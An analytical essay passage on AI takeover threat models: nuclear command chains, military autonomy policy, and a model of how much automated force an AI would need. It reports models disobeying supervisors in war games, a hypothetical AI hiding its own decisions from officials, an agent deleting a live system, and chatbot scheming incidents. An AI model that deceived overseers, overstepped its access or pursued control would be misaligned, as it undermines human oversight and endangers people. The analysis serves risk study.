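In Scientific American, Vermeer accepts that somebody could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to. But he opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. The first three measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a government, and people can take them without settling what goals AI systems will have.

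### Separate barriers or linked ones

Four requirements sound like four layers of protection, but how much they protect depends on whether an AI that meets one is likely to meet the others. Vermeer and his colleagues gave them no probabilities, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose that some future AI has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, and that the four are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the rest. The chance that it meets all four is:

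0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

This is about 6 per cent. Now suppose that a single ability determines whether an AI meets the requirements, so that it meets either all four or none. Each requirement still has a 50 per cent chance on its own, but the chance of meeting all four is now 50 per cent as well. If the link is strong but not perfect, the chance is somewhat lower. The same four estimates can therefore give results that differ by a factor of eight.

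Sceptics tend to prefer the independent model because the requirements look like different problems. Persuading people takes skill with language and an understanding of what they want, while running a power station without people takes robots, spare parts and eventually mines. An AI could be superb at persuasion and no closer to running a power station. Each requirement also gives people another chance to notice something and intervene.

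People who expect a takeover reply that the later probabilities must be conditional on the earlier ones. To judge whether an AI could survive without humans, we have to assume that it has already taken control of chemical plants and hidden this from the world. An AI that could do so is probably far more capable than the one we started with, so they think 50 per cent is too low for the last step. They call the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Anybody can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 per cent. For example, ten stages at 90 per cent each have a combined probability of only 35 per cent.

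Someone can just as easily make the opposite mistake: listing many routes to disaster and slightly overestimating the chance of each can make disaster look almost certain. If ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

Neither simple model fits RAND's list very well. Greater ability might plausibly help an AI to gain physical control, deceive people and operate without them, but it wouldn't give the AI the objective of killing everyone. If an AI with one of these three abilities always has the other two, and the objective is independent of them, the illustrative figure is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Some of the requirements also conflict, because controlling more factories and robots makes it harder for an AI to hide. A strong enough conflict could push the figure below 6 per cent.

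The chance of meeting all four conditions can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one, however the conditions are related. If Thorstad is right about motives, the combined chance is tiny even for an AI that meets the other three, unless a person gives it the objective.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such dangers, replied a month after RAND published its report. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to the three methods they examined, and that they had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they were.

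Its main argument is that the team should have asked whether an AI could take control, rather than whether it could kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because most people give up once they are shown that resistance is hopeless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, "by any means and over any timespan".

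This would remove most of the obstacles that RAND found. An AI that already ruled the world wouldn't have to hide its chemical plants. It could spend decades having people build the robots that would replace them, and send people to find every isolated community. Of the four requirements, only the objective would still be in doubt. The reply is therefore a version of the linked model in which control, rather than intelligence alone, lets the AI meet the other three.

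One reader complained in the comments that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that the reply should have named a strategy an AI could actually use. The first complaint is fair to RAND, but a study limited to extinction offers little reassurance to anyone who fears living under an AI's permanent rule. The second is harder to answer. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate what people believe through the media, or steal from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed, but it admits that all this is speculative.

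The bombing of Rotterdam shows that an attacker who already has overwhelming force needn't kill many people to gain control. The German army had invaded the Netherlands four days earlier and already had troops in the city, and it threatened to bomb other cities too. A small number of deaths was enough because the Dutch could see that the attacker could inflict many more. (The figure also leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting.) A power-limited AI starts without an army, and the example doesn't show how it would get one, or the equivalent of one, which is what the sceptics want to know.

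RAND's figures on survival therefore provide very little evidence about whether an AI could take control. The nuclear calculation assumes the AI controls the weapons. An AI that could launch 12,000 warheads might not have to launch any, because the threat alone could make governments negotiate.

The four requirements are more useful, although they change when the aim is control. An AI would have to want power, which is a more likely aim than extinction. It could leave people alive to run the power stations, at least at first, so it wouldn't initially need to meet the fourth requirement. Removing that requirement from the independent model doubles the illustrative figure from about 6 to 12.5 per cent, even without allowing for the more likely motive. The AI would still have to gain control of physical systems, and enough people would have to help it or fail to notice. RAND's study shows why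 these two requirements matter, but doesn't measure how hard they would be to meet.

RAND researchers have since worked more directly on loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments and developers should prepare for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

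The extinction study contains one finding about control, which concerns nuclear weapons. The team considered three ways AI might lead to their use: a government could build AI into its decision-making, an AI could deceive the people authorised to launch, or it could gain unauthorised access to the systems. ABC News quotes the report's conclusion that AI could not cause a launch "at present", because of strict safeguards in the command and control systems. The team added that this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions or if it gained access without permission. The conclusion therefore depends on the safeguards staying as they are, unlike the team's estimate of the survivors, which depends mainly on the number of warheads.

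## Nuclear weapons and the people who must approve a launch

The safeguards behind that finding are mostly people. Carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons requires the cooperation of more people than it does for any other weapon, so if human approval can stop an AI anywhere, it should be able to stop one from launching them.

### From the president to the crews

The US military calls the people, equipment and procedures that connect the president to nuclear weapons "nuclear command, control and communications", or NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork of more than 250 components built up over decades, including satellites, radars, phone lines and flying command posts.

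If another country launched missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of the engines within minutes, and ground radars would then track the missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, which leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide.

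Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. The president doesn't need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, according to the 2020 edition of the *Defense Primer*. Advisers can object, but they must pass the order on if the president insists. A command centre then sends it as a coded message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. In an underground launch centre, two officers check that the message is genuine and must then turn their keys at the same time. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, and normally a second crew in another launch centre must also turn its keys. On submarines, too, several officers must act together to launch.

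All this has to meet what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. The "never" half is one reason the United States keeps its launch systems off the public internet, since a false order or a software fault could arrive through any outside connection. Some of the equipment is also very old. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that relays orders to the crews. But the separation lasts only as long as engineers maintain it, and Cortino and Murphy note that the new communications rely on "internet-like networks and digital services", which may not all have been proven under wartime conditions.

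Other countries have different arrangements and publish less about them. In Britain the prime minister decides, while India and Pakistan give the authority to councils. Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for sending an authorisation, but outsiders aren't certain whether all three must agree. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers have said that a few people in a bunker made the final decision, but how Perimeter works now is secret. A North Korean law of 2022 calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but nobody outside the country knows what "automatic" means in practice.

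### Who could refuse

An AI in a commercial datacentre therefore has no direct path to a launch, at least in the United States, because it has no connection to the launch systems and no authority to give an order. A forged order would have to convince trained people in several places, any of whom could refuse to continue. They are also less likely than a bank officer to approve something out of habit, since the officer releases transfers all day and may stop reading them, while no missile crew has ever received a real order to fire.

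The crews, however, check only that the order is genuine, and they know almost nothing about why the president gave it. Officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, but the military doesn't encourage them to judge whether a legal one is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. This was harsh, but it fits the "always" half of the requirement, because an enemy might not fear a deterrent whose crews stopped to debate. The crews are therefore a strong barrier against an impostor but a much weaker one against a misinformed president.

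People can also intervene earlier, when the warning comes in. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at the command centre of a new satellite warning system. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were very bad.

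Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. His job was to report the warning to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

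Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can overrule a machine under extreme pressure, but it is one case. He said afterwards that he had never been sure, and he thought colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. If they had, their superiors might still have doubted it. Petrov could also compare the satellite warning with radar data. US officers made a similar check in November 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on live screens as a massive Soviet attack. They checked the sensors directly and found no sign of one. If the satellite and radar data had both reached Petrov through the same faulty software, he would have had much less reason to doubt the warning.

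### What the decision-makers are told

An AI could bring about a launch without giving the order if it influenced what the people who give it believe. Suppose a president has ten minutes to consider forty reports. The staff use an AI to condense the reports into a page and suggest three responses. The summary presents a doubtful sensor reading as confirmed, and the list leaves out the option of waiting. The president still makes the decision and two people still turn the keys, so nobody has broken any rule about human approval.

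The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that menus like this one may omit the more creative responses a person would think of. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, which is especially dangerous because AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. An analysis in War on the Rocks adds that errors can spread unnoticed through a complex system, whether or not people remain in the decision-making loop. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that even current systems could start one by speeding up a crisis, reinforcing people's blind spots and giving leaders far more information than they can absorb.

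An AI can shape official warnings and summaries only if somebody installs it where they are made, and this has begun to happen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US plan to connect the command systems of all the armed services, with AI helping to interpret incoming information. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* finds that AI is being integrated but that the safety frameworks for managing it are missing.

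AI could also make mistakes less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. A program that could tell sunlit clouds from rocket engines would have prevented the false alarm that Petrov had to judge. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. AI's effect depends largely on whether people can still check its output against information that hasn't passed through it.

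AI could therefore plausibly help cause a nuclear war, but that is very different from commanding the arsenal. Commanding it means choosing the targets and the timing, and being able to hold fire in return for concessions. An AI that can only mislead a president can't make credible nuclear threats, because it can't guarantee that the missiles will launch or that they will be held back. A nuclear war would also risk destroying the power stations and chip factories the AI needs, and would bring it no closer to governing anyone unless it could survive and exploit the chaos.

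The two claims differ less if leaders rely on an AI's advice for years, as the managers do in Sotala's corporation example. Such an AI might steer a country's nuclear policy without having access to a weapon. But a president hears from many people, some of whom want the AI's advice to be wrong, so the president would have to depend on it much more deeply than on an AI that summarises reports.

### Language models in simulated crises

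Fujimoto and Benz summarise two studies of how language models behave when they role-play a nuclear crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, play military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated nations. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A year later, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for twelve newer models. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

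In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and were described in words, without numbers to show which was more extreme.

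Payne also added accidents to the game. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model received notice that the change was accidental.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
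| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

These counts are out of fourteen because each model played twelve games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself. Payne reports them as percentages. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic weapons threaten an enemy's homeland. The models readily used tactical weapons but very rarely chose all-out war, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in another, but accidents turned both into all-out war.

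The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Nuclear moves made an opponent back down only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

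The game doesn't test whether an AI could get control of nuclear weapons, because the models have them from the start. It also leaves out most of the command chain. With no advisers to object and no crews to check an order, an accident can turn a limited strike into all-out war in a single step. Some of the aggression may come from the roles, since the instructions described one leader as unpredictable and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A model may also take risks in a game that it would not take if it believed people would die, and nobody can test this with real weapons.

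The results are more useful as a warning about taking advice from AI. A staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it cautious, but a real nuclear crisis has a very short deadline. Payne also cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models handled a crisis between the United States and China more aggressively than national security experts did. But that experiment only compares models with people. To measure the danger of bad advice, researchers would need to put a person in charge, give them an AI adviser and some false warnings, and see how often the person judged the warnings to be false, as Petrov did.

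### Promises of human control

Governments have found it fairly easy to promise that a machine will never decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

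The promises differ in how much of the process they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision. The US Congress went no further in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Neither statement would rule out the misleading summary. A promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 is broader, because it covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration repeated the American version in May 2026. But the human who informs the president could still be somebody who forwards the AI's page without checking it. The Arms Control Association also finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

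Trump and Xi made further promises at two meetings in late 2026, but these did not settle the question. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November they met in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The November agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is vague, and Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

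Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments still have not formally committed to renounce AI that launches weapons on its own. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, also expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House is still fairly hopeful about agreements on AI. It argues that because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, a deal made now could stay relevant for years even if the models change every few months.

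A government might also have a reason to remove people from the launch process. A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader can still back down. A machine that would retaliate automatically removes that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and their earlier experiments suggest that people may find automated threats more credible because humans have less control over them. A leader who feared losing a war might find automation attractive for this reason. If that leader adopted it, an AI would no longer need to get past the people who must approve a launch.

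## Armed forces that use AI under human supervision

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but armed forces regularly use conventional weapons, on the authority of people far below the president. An AI trying to misuse conventional weapons would need fewer formal approvals than for a nuclear launch. But it would need the help of many more people, which is the sceptics' main argument.

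### Why hacking an army does not give command of it

An American M1 Abrams tank has a crew of four. It can travel a little over 400 kilometres by road on a full load of about 1,900 litres of fuel, and then somebody has to bring more by truck. An AI that broke into a brigade's network could read its plans and send false, perhaps very convincing, orders, but it couldn't drive the tank. If the crew were ordered to shell their own capital, any of them could refuse, and so could the officers who passed on the order.

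Even unmanned aircraft need a lot of people. The US Air Force has estimated that keeping one patrol of Predator or Reaper drones in the air around the clock takes more than 150 people, including pilots, mechanics and intelligence analysts.

Breaking into an army's systems therefore mostly damages the army. An AI that shut down the fuel trucks would weaken its opponents, but it would still have no force of its own. To gain one, it would have to keep thousands of people working for it for weeks, either with their agreement or without their knowledge. This makes Steckler's view that hard power is difficult to seize much more plausible. Armies depend on people in this way now, but they are trying to automate much of the work.

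### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. As DefenseScoop (2023) reported, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although many people believe it does one or the other. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the 2023 update that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the aim is still to leave room for "appropriate levels of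 human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgement hours before a shot, by deciding where to switch the weapon on and what it may attack.

Suppose forty attack drones arrive at an American air base, one every three seconds. Software tracks them and aims a gun. With a human in the loop, the gun doesn't fire until a sergeant presses a button for each target. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while she watches, and she can press a button to stop it. Now suppose the software mistakes a returning rescue helicopter for a drone. If the sergeant is in the loop, the helicopter is safe as long as she does nothing, but if she is on the loop, she has to notice the mistake and stop the gun within a few seconds.

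The directive permits both arrangements. It also exempts supervised defences of this kind from its strictest review, because an attack may come too fast for people to approve each shot. Autonomous weapons without an exemption need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them.

It is hard to tell how strict this review is in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had granted waivers. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. But DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon still disclosed little about how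 it applied the directive to particular weapons.

The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published, so the revision may be late or finished but not public.

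The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping it "robust, steerable, controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if revised procedures shortened testing or left operators less able to exercise judgement. He pointed out that the current procedures are also meant to ensure that weapons operate only within set areas and that people can stop them. These last two safeguards would matter most against a rogue AI, provided they didn't depend on software it controlled.

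### How far AI had entered by late 2026

Military use of AI is most advanced in targeting. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a shared map and helps analysts find targets. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in an American army corps could use it to roughly match a targeting operation that had taken more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. By September 2026, a Defense One headline was calling Maven "the Pentagon's everything app". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon has used AI-powered systems in its large operations in Venezuela and Iran.

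This matters for the organisational objection even though people still approve the strikes. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, there are 1,980 fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

The directive's definition of a weapon also fits this software badly. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the AI-enabled "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The drone that carries out the strike may be simple, but the software has chosen its target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

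In 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to help military staffs draft and test plans. Fujimoto and Benz describe commercial command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains to soldiers. The Air Force uses a system called PANDA to predict which aircraft parts will fail and tell mechanics which ones to replace, but the mechanics still do the repairs.

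The Pentagon is building a large organisation for drones. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, on a level with the commands that run operations in Europe or the Pacific. A four-star officer will lead it, and each service will add its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

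An announced programme may not produce a working force. An earlier programme, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 but reportedly delivered hundreds. Fujimoto and Benz also mention that in 2025 Congress's auditors urged the Pentagon to develop a way to measure progress on its plan to connect the armed services' command systems, which suggests that it didn't have a good one.

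Much of the recent effort to remove slow human steps concerns buying weapons, not firing them. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the new command is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. Two directives on defences against drones had a similar purpose. When the first came out in October, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected version of the related guidance in November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes it as an attempt to reform lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. Faster purchasing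 doesn't remove human supervision, but it may leave less time to find out what the software does when its supervisor isn't paying attention.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The companies that supply AI can also restrict how armed forces use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

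On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states.

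The government made two parallel designations, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results so far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but blocks the wider measures against Anthropic. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes her finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

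On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. Judge Lin's ruling in Anthropic's favour remained in effect after the September decision.

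The dispute was about what people may do with an AI, not about an AI that disobeys them, but it bears on the objection that a soldier can refuse an order. The Pentagon regarded software that might refuse as a military risk, and two judges accepted that it could. The Pentagon's position has a reasonable democratic argument behind it, since voters elect a government to command the army, and a supplier that could restrict the army's software in wartime would have considerable power over it. But under that position, software that replaces a soldier would not have the soldier's ability to refuse.

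Suppliers' terms are not a dependable substitute either. A government can find another supplier, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would bind every supplier and would not depend on one company's willingness to lose a customer.

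### Competition without a break-in

People who expect a takeover can accept everything sceptics say about armies today and still argue that armed forces will remove the slow human steps themselves, because acting faster is an advantage in war. An AI would then not need to break in or forge an order. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that some senior American defence leaders have said the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

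The war in Ukraine supports part of this. When jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone is useless unless it can finish the attack by itself, and both sides have developed software for this. But both sides' pilots also control some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming can't affect. Competition leads armies to adopt whatever works, and sometimes that is a technology that keeps a human in control.

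Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (August 2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply the reply to civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not between great powers. They argue about what might happen in such wars rather than studying cases in which it did. A government that is short of time and people may put AI into its command, intelligence and supply systems before anyone has tested it properly. It may then give the AI more information, let it issue orders and stop requiring human approval. If the AI misbehaves, outsiders may be unable to detect it, identify the cause, or safely reach the machines to turn them off.

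Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and give no probabilities. They are unsure whether small wars add much to the existing pressure from general competition over AI, and the hypothesis applies only if lesser powers get hold of very capable AI. They also raise the objection that commanders at war may become more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure could be disastrous. They add that making an AI safe might reduce its performance only slightly, and that an AI that helped officials to supervise could strengthen a weak government.

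Commanders are likely to be cautious, since none wants a drone that attacks its own side. But caution protects best against an erratic AI. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it had enough access would pass the tests a cautious commander is likely to set, and might even look like the most reliable system available.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI goes wrong using only the access it was authorised to have. A defence ministry hires a company to run its supply chains with an AI, and gives the AI access to inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. Political pressure leaves little time for testing. The AI pursues its efficiency targets aggressively, starts to reroute supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended. When officials ask why,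 its explanations satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding for itself.

Over six months, the supply system comes to depend on these decisions, so overriding them would disrupt operations. When a real shortage occurs during fighting, forward units run out of supplies because of the earlier rerouting. The ministry discovers the problem only then, when it can no longer fix it quickly.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that AI already has the abilities this would need. They cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. They also cite a project that examined more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly, and found 698 credible incidents of scheming behaviour such as deceiving users. That is about 0.4 per cent, but the rate across all conversations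 may be lower, because people may be more likely to share strange conversations than ordinary ones. Neither example comes close to six months of unnoticed drift inside a ministry, and Amazon's outage was obvious while it was happening.

The AI in this scenario does its assigned job badly and harms its own side, but it is not trying to gain power. To take over, an AI in the same position would need aims of its own and a way to achieve them through its influence over supplies. It could perhaps delay fuel for units that it expected to act against it. But that would only let it obstruct soldiers, not command them, and quartermasters could go back to telephones and paper if they still remembered how. Bollinger and colleagues also point out that such drift can leave evidence in ordinary records, for example when purchases concentrate on fewer suppliers or spending departs from the stated strategy.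 Auditors could look for this evidence without understanding the AI.

### How much force would have to be automated

People still do many of the most basic military jobs, such as loading ammunition, refuelling vehicles, repairing engines, guarding bases and holding ground. An AI that seized every drone at an airfield might get one attack out of them before they needed fuel and weapons from a ground crew. Automated firing would therefore give an AI lasting control only if somebody also automated the upkeep, or if ground crews kept working without knowing whose orders they were following.

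Human approval is a weaker barrier, because people sometimes approve what they can't check. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and British investigators found that their training had taught them to trust the software. They could have refused to fire, but they had little information they could use to question the classification. An analyst reviewing AI-generated targets can check them more reliably if there is time to examine the original images, but less reliably if the same system chose which images to show.

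A simple model gives a rough idea of how much automation would be dangerous. Let *a* be the share of a country's military force that can fight without any person's cooperation. Let *d* be the share of the remaining force that stops working if the same software turns against it, because its communications, targeting or supplies depend on it. If an AI gained control of all the automated force, people would have (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) left to fight with. The AI would have the larger force when:

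*a* > (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

If none of the rest of the force depends on the software, the AI needs more than half of the total. If half of the rest depends on the software, a third of the total is enough. If 80 per cent of the rest does, the AI needs about 17 per cent of the total.

Several simplifications in the model make control look easier than it would be. The model treats force as a single quantity and leaves out both the ground crews and other countries, whose forces might join in against the AI. It also assumes that one AI could seize everything at once, although an army buys software from many companies. Other omissions make control look harder. An AI might not have to win a battle if soldiers believed its orders were genuine, or if it had human allies, as in a coup.

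Neither share is public, but *a* must still be small in the United States, where most military force consists of crewed ships and aircraft, armoured vehicles and infantry. *d* is probably larger and could grow much faster, since a tank can become dependent on new software while keeping its crew. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would limit *a* but not *d*.

Armed forces can reduce that dependence by practising without the software. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. A brigade could similarly spend a week each year choosing targets and moving fuel with its AI systems switched off, so that its commanders could find out how much of the brigade still worked.

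## Cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure

An AI that couldn't command an army might still try to cut off the electricity and water that the army and everyone else depend on. To do so, it would have to attack industrial control systems, the computers and devices that operate infrastructure such as substations, pumps and valves. Hackers have attacked these systems many times, so there is a record of how much damage they did and how long recovery took.

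### Ukraine's blackouts and Iran's centrifuges

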